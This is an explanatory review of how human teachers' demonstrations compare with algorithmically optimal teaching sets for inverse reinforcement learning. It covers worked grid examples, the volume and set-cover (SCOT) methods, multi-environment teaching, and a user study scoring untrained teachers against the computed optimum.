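# How human teachers' demonstrations compare with algorithmically optimal teaching sets

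## Teaching by demonstration and what makes a demonstration informative

Learning from demonstration lets people teach robots and software agents new tasks without a programmer. A person performs the task while the agent records the states and actions, and a learning algorithm turns that record into behaviour the agent can produce on its own. A demonstration is one such sequence of states and actions, from a start state to the end of the task. How well the method works depends heavily on the teacher, because one demonstration may be enough to determine what the agent should do in almost every state, when ten others would not be.

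Given the goal and the learning algorithm, a computer can search for the few demonstrations that would teach that goal best. This optimal teaching set is a benchmark for human teachers. Earlier work had dealt with classification, where the learner only labels each item. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended the benchmark to tasks that take a series of actions and compared untrained people's teaching with it.

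### A task as a decision process

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, the reward for each state, and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

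Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example on a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell is the goal, and reaching it ends the task. The top-middle cell is grey and the other five are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value.

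Most work in this area assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of the state's features. In the grid the features are the two colours, so the reward weights for white and grey determine the reward of every cell. Suppose both weights are negative, so that every cell lowers the agent's total reward. From the top-right cell the agent can reach the goal in two moves across the grey cell or in four moves around it, and the better route depends on how much worse grey is than white.

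### From choices to reward weights

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner sees behaviour and has to work out the reward that the behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Learning the reward has an advantage over copying the observed actions, because the learner can use the reward to compute what to do in states that nobody demonstrated.

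The inference rests on the assumption that the teacher acts optimally. If the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*, then *a* must be worth at least as much as every alternative *b*. Now let μ(*s*,*a*) stand for the discounted feature counts of that choice, meaning how often the agent can expect to meet each feature after taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally from then on, with later meetings counting for less. Multiply each count by its reward weight, add up, and the result is the value of the action. Writing *w* for the list of weights, the teacher's choice implies

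*w* · (μ(*s*,*a*) − μ(*s*,*b*)) ≥ 0, for every alternative *b*.

Each possible list of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The inequality defines a flat boundary through the origin, and the learner can discard every point on one side, which leaves a half-space. A demonstration contains several choices, each with several rejected alternatives, so it gives many such inequalities, and the true weights lie in the region that satisfies all of them.

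Suppose a teacher in the grid starts in the top-right cell and walks around the grey one. The detour passes through five white cells, and the short route passes through white, grey and white. After cancelling common terms, the inequality reduces to the grey weight being at most 2.539 times the white weight (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³). If a white cell's reward is −1, a grey cell's must be −2.539 or lower. The learner can also conclude that white cells bring no positive reward, since otherwise the teacher would have put off reaching the goal to collect more. Any weights that meet both conditions give the right action in all six cells, so the learner has nothing else to learn.

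If the same teacher starts in the bottom-right cell, the goal is three moves away whether or not the path crosses the grey cell, so keeping to white shows only that grey is no better than white. Equal weights remain possible, and a learner that settled on them would cross the grey cell when placed in the top right. Both demonstrations perform the task flawlessly, but if each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the bottom-right start leaves one eighth of the candidate weights possible and the top-right start leaves about one twentieth. Cakmak and Lopes call this fraction the learner's uncertainty, and here it is called the remaining volume.

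No number of demonstrations can determine the weights completely. Every boundary passes through the origin, so doubling all the weights does not change which behaviour is optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even unlimited data from an expert identify the reward only up to a "potential" attached to each state, which is roughly an amount of reward that the agent gains on entering the state and loses on leaving it. Brown and Niekum therefore ask the teacher to convey only the whole set of weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal. They prove that a learner with any weights from this set does as well as the teacher by the teacher's standards, as long as the weights do not make all states equally good.

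### The teaching problem

Algorithmic teaching, or machine teaching, is the study of how a teacher who knows the target should choose examples for a learner who does not. In the grid, the teacher picks the start cell and already knows the weights. The standard example is a classification problem in which points lie on a line between 0 and 1, and those below a hidden threshold are negative and the rest positive. The learner places its own threshold somewhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one it has seen.

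Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare three ways for this learner to get within 0.001 of the true threshold. With randomly drawn examples it needs on the order of 1,000, because the gap between neighbouring points shrinks only in inverse proportion to their number. A learner that can ask for the label of any point needs about 10, because each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie. A teacher can reach any level of accuracy with two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above.

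Most of the random examples are wasted because they fall far from the threshold, where the learner could have guessed the label. The learner that asks questions has to search for the threshold, which the teacher already knows. Brown and Niekum point out that the size of an optimal teaching set is therefore a lower bound on the number of questions a learner would have to ask. In tasks with a series of actions, the counterpart of a point beside the threshold is a break-even state, where two courses of action are almost equally good. The top-right cell of the grid is a break-even state if the true penalty for grey is a little over 2.54 times the penalty for white.

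Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a concept class as the size of the optimal teaching set for its hardest concept. The optimal set for a concept is the shortest list of examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is 2 for thresholds on a line, but it can be very large even for classes that look simple. In one class they describe, one concept includes every item and each of the others leaves out a single item. One negative example is enough to teach any of the others, but teaching the concept that includes everything requires showing every item, because each positive example rules out only one rival. The definition also requires that any learner consistent with the examples arrive at the target, which prevents teacher and learner from agreeing beforehand on a code in which, say, choosing item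 7 stands for concept 7.

Brown and Niekum define the teaching problem for IRL as finding the fewest demonstrations from which the learner will recover reward weights that give it a nearly optimal policy, meaning one that falls short of the teacher's policy by at most a fixed amount under the teacher's reward. The problem has two levels because the teacher must work out what the learner would infer from a set of demonstrations in order to evaluate it.

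A teacher may know the target but be unable to pass it on directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell types of rock apart but cannot place that ability in a student's head, and so picks out samples to show. People who teach robots are in much the same position. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, note that demonstrators typically know the target only implicitly, through their own skill at the task. This makes the comparison with the algorithm a little uneven, because the algorithm starts with the target weights as explicit numbers.

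The algorithm's second advantage is knowledge of the learner. Zhu and colleagues show how much this matters with a learner that has to find the slope of a line through the origin. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one point on the line teaches the slope exactly. If it uses ridge regression, a variant that pulls estimates towards zero, the same point produces a line that is too flat, so the best teacher places the point off the line to compensate. A teaching set that is optimal for one learner may therefore be poor for another. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, a set of classification experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) argue that human teaching is largely tuned to human learners, and that we should not expect it to be optimal for an arbitrary machine.

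### Choosing a situation and carrying out the task

A demonstration can teach poorly for two unrelated reasons. The teacher may choose a start state that reveals little, such as the bottom-right cell, or may choose a good one but perform badly, by hesitating, taking a roundabout path or dropping the object. An uninformative start state leaves the learner with many candidate weights besides the true ones, whereas a wrong move can lead a learner using the inequality above to rule out the true weights. Bayesian IRL, for example, reduces this risk by treating each choice as evidence of limited strength, with a parameter for how far to trust the teacher.

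The choice of start state strongly affects how many demonstrations a learner needs, even when the teacher performs perfectly. In Cakmak and Lopes's simulations, every demonstration followed the optimal policy and only the start states differed. With random start states, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as with computed ones on two of the navigation tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

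Research on robot learning has often failed to separate choosing what to demonstrate from performing it well. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, note that researchers use "data quality" to mean both how proficient the expert is and how much of the state space the data cover. Their experiments on learners that copy actions directly give reason to treat these separately. In several sets of human demonstrations, less consistent actions in each state were often associated with worse results, but a greater variety of states was not reliably associated with better ones. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, found that earlier evaluations of teachers had looked mostly at physical skill. They repeat an older list of problems: undemonstrated states, ambiguous demonstrations and unsuccessful ones. Undemonstrated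 states come from poor choices about what to show, unsuccessful demonstrations come from poor execution, and ambiguity can come from either.

A fair comparison with the computed optimum has to hold fixed either the teacher's skill at choosing demonstrations or their skill at performing them. Two studies fixed performance, so any shortfall in their results comes from the teachers' choices. In Cakmak and Lopes's study, participants clicked a square of a map on a web page, and the program drew the optimal path from there. In Aoyama and Howard's, participants marked two states of a simulated pendulum, and the program supplied the matching motor commands with a little random error added.

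When people move a real or simulated robot arm themselves, the result depends on both how well they choose demonstrations and how well they perform them, and the two can conflict. Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, point out that a robot that requests demonstrations spares the person from choosing them, but that requests which jump from one situation to another add to the person's mental load and may cause more errors. Their study of 26 people therefore measured failed attempts and the time people spent. Sena and Howard note that, outside toy problems, researchers can rarely define a robot task and the learner precisely enough to compute an optimum. The cleanest comparisons therefore come from grids and simulations, while studies on physical robots mostly have to use an approximate optimum.

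The threshold task gives reason to expect a gap between human and optimal teaching. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand, using as few examples as they felt necessary. None began near their own dividing line, and they used about eight examples on average when two would have been enough. However, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that participants who were showing a task behaved differently from those who were just doing it, and that standard IRL algorithms learned better from the people showing it. For tasks that take a series of actions, these studies leave open how far people's demonstrations fall short of the optimal set, which informative situations they leave out, and how much advice, practice, feedback or requests from the learner can narrow the gap.

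## How the most informative demonstrations are computed

A program that knows the true reward weights searches for the most informative demonstrations. It computes which weights a learner could not rule out after seeing each candidate, and keeps the candidates that leave the fewest. Cakmak and Lopes introduced this search, and later methods mostly change how the program scores a set of demonstrations.

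### Sampling weights and counting

The search starts from a box of candidate weights, each between −*M* and *M*, where *M* is a bound the designer picks to give the task a sensible scale. The program draws many weight lists uniformly at random from this box. For any set of demonstrations, it then counts the sampled lists that satisfy all the inequalities described in the previous section, one for each rejected alternative at each step. The share that satisfy them all is an estimate of the fraction of the box's volume that remains.

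1. Compute an optimal policy from the true weights.
2. For every permitted start state, generate the path that the policy takes from there, and count how many sampled lists would remain if the teacher added this path to the set.
3. Add the path that leaves the fewest.
4. Repeat until the remaining volume falls below a threshold.

When two actions are equally good, the policy chooses one at random, so one start state can produce several paths. The program then picks the start state with the best average result, samples paths from it, and adds the best one if it lowers the count.

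Choosing one demonstration at a time, known as greedy selection, is a shortcut. A map with 50 possible start squares has more than two million sets of five, and the program would have to score every one to be sure of finding the best. Greedy selection scores 50 candidates per round.

### A worked example with two roads

Suppose a short road of *d* dark squares and a detour of *l* light squares both lead from the start to the goal. All squares of the same color have the same cost. The learner knows only that both costs are between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dark square actually costs ten times as much as a light one. This example leaves out discounting to keep the arithmetic short.

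Let the ratio *r* = *l*/*d* be the length of the detour relative to the short road. The teacher takes the detour whenever *r* is below 10, from which the learner can conclude that a dark square costs at least *r* times as much as a light one. All possible pairs of costs form a square with sides of length 1, and the pairs that meet this condition form a triangle with height 1 and base 1/*r*, so the remaining volume is 1/(2*r*) for any *r* of 1 or more. If *r* is above 10, the teacher takes the dark road, and the learner can conclude that the cost ratio is at most *r*, which leaves a volume of 1 − 1/(2*r*).

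| Start | Teacher's route | Volume left by this demonstration alone | Volume left if added to *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one sensible route | That route | 100% | 5.6% |
| *r* = 1 | Detour | 50% | 5.6% |
| *r* = 5 | Detour | 10% | 5.6% |
| *r* = 9 | Detour | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| *r* = 11 | Dark road | 95.5% | 1.0% |
| *r* = 20 | Dark road | 97.5% | 3.1% |

In the first round the program picks the start with *r* = 9, which leaves about 556 of 10,000 sampled pairs of costs. The start with *r* = 11 would rule out few pairs by itself, because most have a ratio below 11. In the second round, however, it is the best choice available, because it removes about 455 of the remaining 556. Together, the two demonstrations place the ratio between 9 and 11.

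Both of these starts are next to the break-even state, where the detour would be exactly ten times as long as the short road. If every candidate learner would take the same route from a start, a demonstration from it doesn't reduce the volume, however well the teacher performs. The start with *r* = 5 is fairly informative on its own but adds nothing after *r* = 9, which already rules out everything *r* = 5 would.

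No start square is informative for every target. If the true ratio were 2, a teacher starting at *r* = 9 would take the dark road, and the learner would still have 94.4 percent of the candidates left. A person choosing a start square therefore needs a fairly exact idea of the trade-off in the task, and has to find the square where its two sides nearly balance.

### The sets chosen in four navigation tasks

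Cakmak and Lopes ran the search on two grid maps with obstacles. Each map has three kinds of square, each with its own weight. In the first map, the goal is a star in one corner, and the agent crosses light or dark squares to reach it. The second map has two goals in two corners, a star and a diamond, and all other open squares are light. They used each map for two tasks. Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), lists the tasks with their exact weights.

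| Task | Reward weights | Demonstrations chosen | Remaining volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | star 2, light −1, dark −1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | star 2, light −1, dark −10 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | star 1, diamond 1, light −1 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 4 | star 1, diamond 2, light −1 | 2 | 0.027 |

In Task 1 the colour of a square makes no difference, so the best policy is to take the shortest path. The program chose the farthest square from which the two ways round the map are equally long. In Task 2 it chose the square where the extra length of the light path just about balances the extra cost of the dark one, and from there the teacher takes the longer, light path. The Task 1 square would be a poor choice for Task 2 because, as with the *r* = 1 start in the two-road example, a teacher who took the light path from there would not rule out that light and dark squares cost the same.

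Task 3 needs two demonstrations. An agent that starts near the midpoint between the goals and goes to the star might value both goals equally, or it might be avoiding the diamond. A second demonstration that starts near the midpoint and ends at the diamond rules out avoidance. In Task 4, the diamond is worth one unit more than the star and each step reduces the reward by one unit, so an agent should be willing to walk about one square further for the diamond. The squares from which both goals are equally good are therefore slightly nearer the star, although the paper describes the shift as towards the more valuable goal.

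The 16-fold gain over random start squares mentioned in the previous section applies to Tasks 1 and 2, and the 8-fold gain to Tasks 3 and 4. Since the computed sets held one demonstration in the first pair of tasks and two in the second, both ratios correspond to roughly 16 random demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes measured the remaining volume and how often an IRL agent trained on the demonstrations agreed with the true policy. Learning was harder in Tasks 2 and 4, where the weights are less balanced. Cakmak suggests that in the easier tasks a random demonstration is not much worse than the best one, which matters when comparing people's scores across the four tasks.

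### What the greedy guarantee covers

Cakmak and Lopes prove a bound on how much the greedy shortcut can lose. Their proof uses two properties of the remaining volume. A new demonstration can only remove candidate weights, and a demonstration given later removes at most as much as it would have if given first. The start with *r* = 5 is an example of the second property.

To derive the bound, suppose the best set of *k* demonstrations removes a certain volume and the greedy program has so far removed less. Adding all *k* demonstrations of the best set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy program picks the demonstration that removes the most volume, so it does at least as well. Each round therefore shrinks the gap to at most (1 − 1/*k*) of its size, and after *k* rounds no more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the original gap is left.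 The greedy set thus removes at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the volume that the best set of the same size removes.

The theorem as printed has a sign problem. Cakmak and Lopes define their score as minus the remaining volume, so the inequality would mean that the greedy set leaves at most 63 percent of what the optimal set leaves. No set can leave less than the optimal one, so this could hold only if both left nothing. The bound makes sense for the volume removed, but it is then only a weak guarantee. If the best set left 0.0006 of the volume, as in Task 2, the bound would still allow the greedy set to leave 0.37.

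The greedy shortcut caused no such loss in the four navigation tasks. When the set has only one demonstration, the greedy choice is also the best set, apart from sampling error. With two demonstrations the bound rises to 75 percent, and the greedy pairs in Tasks 3 and 4 removed about 97 percent of the volume, so no other pair could have removed over 3.5 percentage points more. The bound compares sets of equal size, as Cakmak states explicitly in her version of the theorem, so it does not guarantee that the program reaches its threshold with the fewest demonstrations.

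### Covering boundaries instead of shrinking a volume

Brown and Niekum object to using volume as the score, mainly because a small remaining volume does not ensure good behaviour. In the two-road example, the demonstration at *r* = 9 leaves the learner only 5.6 percent of the candidates, but 82 percent of those have a cost ratio above 11. A learner that picked one of the remaining candidates at random would therefore usually take the detour at *r* = 11, where the teacher would take the dark road. The mistake is small in this case, since the detour's total cost is only a tenth higher, but it could be larger in another task. The designer would have to tune the threshold for each task. If it is too strict, the program never stops, and if it is too loose, the teaching set is too small.

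The second difficulty is measuring the volume. A volume of 0.0006 means that about six of 10,000 samples remain, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the number of features grows and the region of consistent weights takes up a smaller share of the box.

Ties cause a third problem. Suppose the map has a start with *r* = 10 exactly, and the teacher shows both roads from it. The learner can conclude that the ratio is exactly 10. The costs with that ratio form a line in the square of possible costs, and a line has no area, so the program computes a volume of zero. With two colours, that result is reasonable. But if there is a third colour that appears in neither demonstration, the possible costs fill a cube and the consistent ones form a flat sheet inside it. The volume is again zero, though the learner knows nothing about the third colour. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the program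 stops for this reason and never shows what to do from one corner of the map. Cakmak and Lopes report no volumes of zero, so their four sets seem to have avoided the problem.

Brown and Niekum's replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), directly targets the region of weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal, without using the volume. The method has the following steps.

1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature counts for every action in every state.
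2. Write down all the inequalities that the policy implies, for every state, whether or not anyone will demonstrate it.
3. Remove each inequality that the others already imply. A linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, can test this one inequality at a time.
4. Generate the optimal path from every start state and note which of the remaining inequalities each path conveys.
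5. Pick the path that conveys the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until every inequality is covered.

In the previous section's grid of two rows and three columns, step 3 leaves only the two inequalities worked out there, one about white cells alone and one comparing grey with white. The path from the top-right cell conveys both, so SCOT returns only that path. The path from the bottom-right cell conveys the inequality about white and a weaker statement about grey, which is not one of the two.

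The volume method and SCOT agree on the two-road map. If the map offers the starts in the table above, only the inequalities from *r* = 9 and *r* = 11 matter, and SCOT chooses those two. But SCOT counts them equally, although the *r* = 9 inequality removes 94.4 percent of the candidates and the *r* = 11 inequality removes 4.5 percent. This makes no difference to a learner that receives the whole set, but the volume method's order is better if teaching stops early.

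Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and action. They trained a learner on each set of demonstrations and measured how often it chose a wrong action.

| Method | Average number of demonstrations | Wrong actions | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
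| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random choices from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stops too soon, and using a hundred times as many samples only partly fixes this. Its sets taught worse than random ones, though the random sets were at least twice as large. When Brown and Niekum ruled out ties by using a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the volume method still chose too few demonstrations from about ten features upwards. Without step 3, SCOT's sets can be much larger, because it also has to cover inequalities that add no information.

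These results are less of a concern for the four navigation tasks, because each has only three features and sampling works well enough in a space that small. Brown and Niekum's test gives reason for caution about scaling the method up and about assuming that an "optimal" set is sufficient.

SCOT is also greedy, and Brown and Niekum describe it as a (1 − 1/*e*) approximation to the smallest teaching set. As with the volume method, that factor applies to how much a fixed number of demonstrations covers. The number needed to cover everything can exceed the minimum by more. Suppose there are six inequalities, and one path conveys the first three, another the last three, and a third the middle four. SCOT takes the third path first and then still needs the other two, so it uses three demonstrations when two would be enough.

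Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, worked out the corresponding result for a learner that copies actions directly without inferring a reward. Finding the smallest teaching set for this learner is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The greedy algorithm's set can be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities one state can convey. The algorithm often does better in practice, and it found the smallest set every time on a family of twelve artificial tasks whose smallest sets the researchers could derive by hand.

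One of their examples shows that near-ties also matter for this kind of learner. A board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges and, if there is a tie, the one farthest to the right. There are 15,624 possible boards, and two are enough to teach the rule to a learner that weighs slot number against number of edges. In the first, the diamond with the most edges is in the first slot and a diamond with one edge fewer is in the last, so picking the former shows that one extra edge outweighs being five slots farther right. In the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher picks the one on the right.

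*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same inequalities to describe what a person can learn from watching a robot, such as how a robot vacuum cleaner trades off the length of its route against its distance from the furniture.

### Several environments and several kinds of feedback

A teaching set computed for one map may be perfect there but not prepare the learner for another. On a map whose longest detour is twice the length of the short road, a teacher can show only that the penalty for a dark square is at least twice that for a light one. That is all the learner needs to know on that map, but the learner might go wrong on a map with *r* = 5.

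Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. A teacher's feedback in an environment can reveal only the part of the weights that lies in the directions given by differences in feature counts between the available paths. If a second environment adds a new direction, some false weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but fail in the second. The simplest case is a map without any dark squares, where even unlimited feedback cannot reveal the weight on dark squares. They also computed the region of consistent weights for 200 random layouts of two by three cells. Some layouts narrowed it to a thin wedge, and others left much of the space open.

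Larian and colleagues' method, Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), collects all the inequalities on the weights that any feedback could convey in any of the training environments. It greedily picks environments until together they cover every inequality, then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction of a path the agent has taken, or an emergency stop. Larian and colleagues translate each type into inequalities. For example, they take an emergency stop to mean that staying put from that moment would have been better than carrying on.

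On a small grid with between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest volume at every number, and comparisons came close only from about 15. A single demonstration rules out many alternatives at once, whereas a comparison yields one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest volume because they can also rank two bad paths against each other, while demonstrations show only that the best path beats the rest. By Brown and Niekum's result, this extra information cannot improve behaviour in the environment where the teacher gave it, since the learner's policy is already optimal there. It can help in a different environment, where one of those bad paths may be the best one left.

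Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 plain grids and 50 environments with lava to avoid, holding back ten of each to test how the learned rewards transferred. With HSCOT's choices, the learner matched the optimal policy on the held-back grids for all four types of feedback and came close to it in the lava environments. The same amount of feedback spread evenly at random left clear losses in nearly all cases. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava environments, against 5.2 and 7.1 for the random choice. HSCOT did worst with emergency stops, which left losses in many places in the lava environments that Larian and colleagues map individually.

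The random baseline is easy to beat, and a program gave all the feedback, without errors. The study's version of HSCOT also removes only duplicate inequalities from its list, not those that others imply. Removing the implied ones cut SCOT's sets to about a quarter of their size in Brown and Niekum's test, so HSCOT's sets may be larger than they need to be. The study is still relevant to the comparison with human teachers, because it shows that a teacher who chooses the environment as well as the start state can choose either one badly. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses new environments for the expert to act in.

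### What "optimal" is relative to

A teaching set is optimal only for a particular score, pool of candidate demonstrations, set of features and learner. Changing any of these can change which set is optimal.

The score also depends on the size of the box. In the small grid, the path from the top-right cell leaves about one fifth of the weights, instead of one twentieth, if the learner already knows that both colours are costs between 0 and 1. The learner ends up with the same policy either way. Volumes from different studies are therefore comparable only if the boxes match. Even within one study, a volume of 0.16 in Task 1 and 0.0006 in Task 2 need not mean that the learner is worse off in Task 1, because some of the remaining weights may produce exactly the right behaviour.

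The candidate demonstrations limit what any teacher can achieve. If a map offers only the ratios 1 and 3, the best demonstration in the two-road example leaves a sixth of the volume, so no teacher can do better. Brown and Niekum allow the size of a teaching set to be counted in paths or in single steps, and the choice affects which demonstrations are best. If a whole path counts as one demonstration, the teacher need not start at the break-even state, because a path that starts further back and passes through it gives the same inequality, but if every step counts, starting further back adds unnecessary steps.

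The features determine what the learner can represent. If squares of every colour shared a single weight, the learner could not represent the two-road task, so no demonstration could teach it.

The most informative demonstrations depend above all on assumptions about the learner. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) describes two learners with the same rewards, one of which has an action that sometimes fails. If the action fails often enough, that learner's best policy changes, and so does the most concise demonstration. Both the volume method and SCOT also assume that the learner treats each demonstrated choice as proof that no alternative was better. Brown and Niekum show that three common IRL methods, including Bayesian IRL, do this if the demonstrations are free of error. Demonstrations that a person gives by moving the robot's arm will contain errors. A learner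 that expects its teacher to choose informative examples can draw stronger conclusions from the same path, so its best set may be smaller.

To calculate the value of a rejected action, both methods also assume that the agent would follow the teacher's policy afterwards, including in states that nobody has demonstrated. A real learner does not yet know that policy, so the volume only approximates what such a learner could rule out.

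In their user study, Cakmak and Lopes kept all of this the same for the program and the participants, and scored participants by the volume their choices left.

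## How untrained teachers scored against the computed optimum

Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people aged 22 to 56 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person taught one of the four navigation tasks. Half of them received written advice on choosing demonstrations, and the other 40, ten per task, relied on their own judgement. Their scores are the main evidence on how people naturally teach tasks that take a series of actions.

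### Teaching by clicking on a map

Participants read that they had to teach a robot to get around a foreign planet for a mission. The instructions expressed the reward weights as battery energy and treasure. In Task 1, dark and light ground used the same battery energy, and in Task 2 dark ground used ten times as much as light ground. In Task 3, the star and the diamond held equal treasure, and in Task 4 the diamond held twice as much as the star.

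Participants clicked a square to see the optimal path from it, then could either submit that path with a "demonstrate" button or try another square. In Tasks 1 and 2, each person submitted a single demonstration. In Tasks 3 and 4, they could submit several but were asked to submit as few as possible. The only guidance on quality was to choose "the most informative paths". Everyone earned $0.25, and Cakmak and Lopes promised $4 to the person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples. If that was one prize for all 80 people, it added about five cents to the average expected pay, so some may not have tried very hard.

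The program drew the paths, so teachers' scores depended only on which start squares they chose and, in Tasks 3 and 4, how many demonstrations they gave.

People could also click neighbouring squares to see where the drawn path switched from one route to the other, which marks the break-even state. This was especially useful in Task 4, because the story gives the amount of treasure at each goal but not how much each step reduces the reward, so nobody could work out from the story alone how much farther the robot should walk for the diamond. In Task 2, participants could find the break-even square from the ten-to-one ratio by counting squares along both routes. Cakmak and Lopes don't report how many squares people tried before submitting one.

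### Scores of the 40 unguided teachers

| Task | Participants who gave an optimal set | Mean remaining volume (standard deviation) | Remaining volume of the optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all ground costs the same | 3 of 10 | 0.34 (0.25) | 0.16 |
| 2: dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 0.54 (0.16) | 0.0006 |
| 3: two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 0.23 (0.14) | 0.035 |
| 4: diamond worth twice the star | 0 of 10 | 0.39 (0.15) | 0.027 |

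Five of the 40 teachers (12.5 percent) found the optimal set. All five worked on Task 1 or Task 3, where the trade-off is even and the best squares are midpoints, which people can find by eye. Tasks 2 and 4 required weighing distance against energy or treasure, and none of the 20 teachers in those groups found the optimal set.

The groups are too small for precise rates. Five successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 27 percent, and even zero in ten is compatible with a rate of 30 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the even and uneven tasks (five in 20 against none in 20) about one time in 20.

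Scores also varied widely between teachers in Task 1. If the three optimal teachers each left 0.16 of the candidate weights, the other seven left 0.42 on average, and the standard deviation implies that at least one of them left more than 0.6. In Task 2, no untrained teacher came close to the optimum. Their mean was 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so none of them can have left less than about 0.04, roughly 60 times the optimum. It was possible to reach the optimum with the interface, since four of the ten people who received advice for Task 2 did so.

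### How the successful teachers described their choices

After teaching, the unguided participants described how they had chosen their demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes take the answers as evidence that the five optimal sets were not the result of luck. One participant had tried to include "as many crossroads as possible" and both colours of ground. Another wanted a route with "several different elements the robot may encounter". In a longer version of this answer in Cakmak's thesis, the participant first thought of starting right beside the goal, then reasoned that a robot with only one lesson needs to see as many obstacles as possible. A third wanted to show how to deal with walls and that the colour of the ground made no difference.

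These answers show thought, but none describes a break-even state. The remark about crossroads comes closest. A path full of obstacles and colours may begin at a break-even state by chance, but it may also begin somewhere uninformative, and Cakmak and Lopes list the wish to include obstacles among the common mistakes in Task 4. They do not say how often the 35 unsuccessful teachers gave similar explanations.

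In a classification experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, many more people described at least part of the optimal teaching strategy than taught optimally. Eighty people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face without guidance, and the optimal sequence was between four and ten examples long. In their written answers, two people described the whole optimal strategy and 18 described part of it. Only one person gave an optimal sequence, and only 17 gave enough examples to single out the right concept.

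The optimal sequences in that experiment were also longer, which could explain why optimal teaching was rarer there than in the navigation tasks. In another classification experiment in Cakmak's thesis, two examples were enough to teach the learner a threshold, and 2 of 20 unguided people gave the optimal pair. However, the number of examples cannot explain the results within the navigation study, because Task 2 needed only one demonstration and nobody found it.

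### Differences, ratios and bits

How far people fell short of the optimum depends heavily on the measure. The simplest is the volume of candidate weights ruled out. In Task 1 the average unguided teacher ruled out 66 percent and the optimal demonstration 84 percent, so people achieved 79 percent of what was possible. In some tasks, people did much worse when measured by the ratio of remaining volumes. In Task 2 the average teacher left 900 times as many candidates as the optimal demonstration.

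Another option is to count how many times a demonstration halves the set of candidates. A demonstration that leaves half of the candidates conveys one bit, one that leaves a quarter conveys two, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the fraction of the volume that remains. In the two-road example of the previous section, the start with *r* = 9 conveys 4.2 bits and the start with *r* = 11 then adds 2.5. Bits are convenient for comparing teaching sets because they add up over successive demonstrations.

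| Task | Volume removed, as a share of the optimum | Ratio of remaining volumes | Bits conveyed by people | Bits conveyed by the optimal set | Shortfall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 46% | 900 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 7 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 63% | 14 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

These figures come from the group means in the previous table, and the shortfalls from unrounded values.

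The share of volume removed makes human teachers look better than they are, because the first few halvings account for most of the volume. A teacher who conveys two bits removes 75 percent of the candidates, so even a perfect teacher can score at most 25 percentage points higher.

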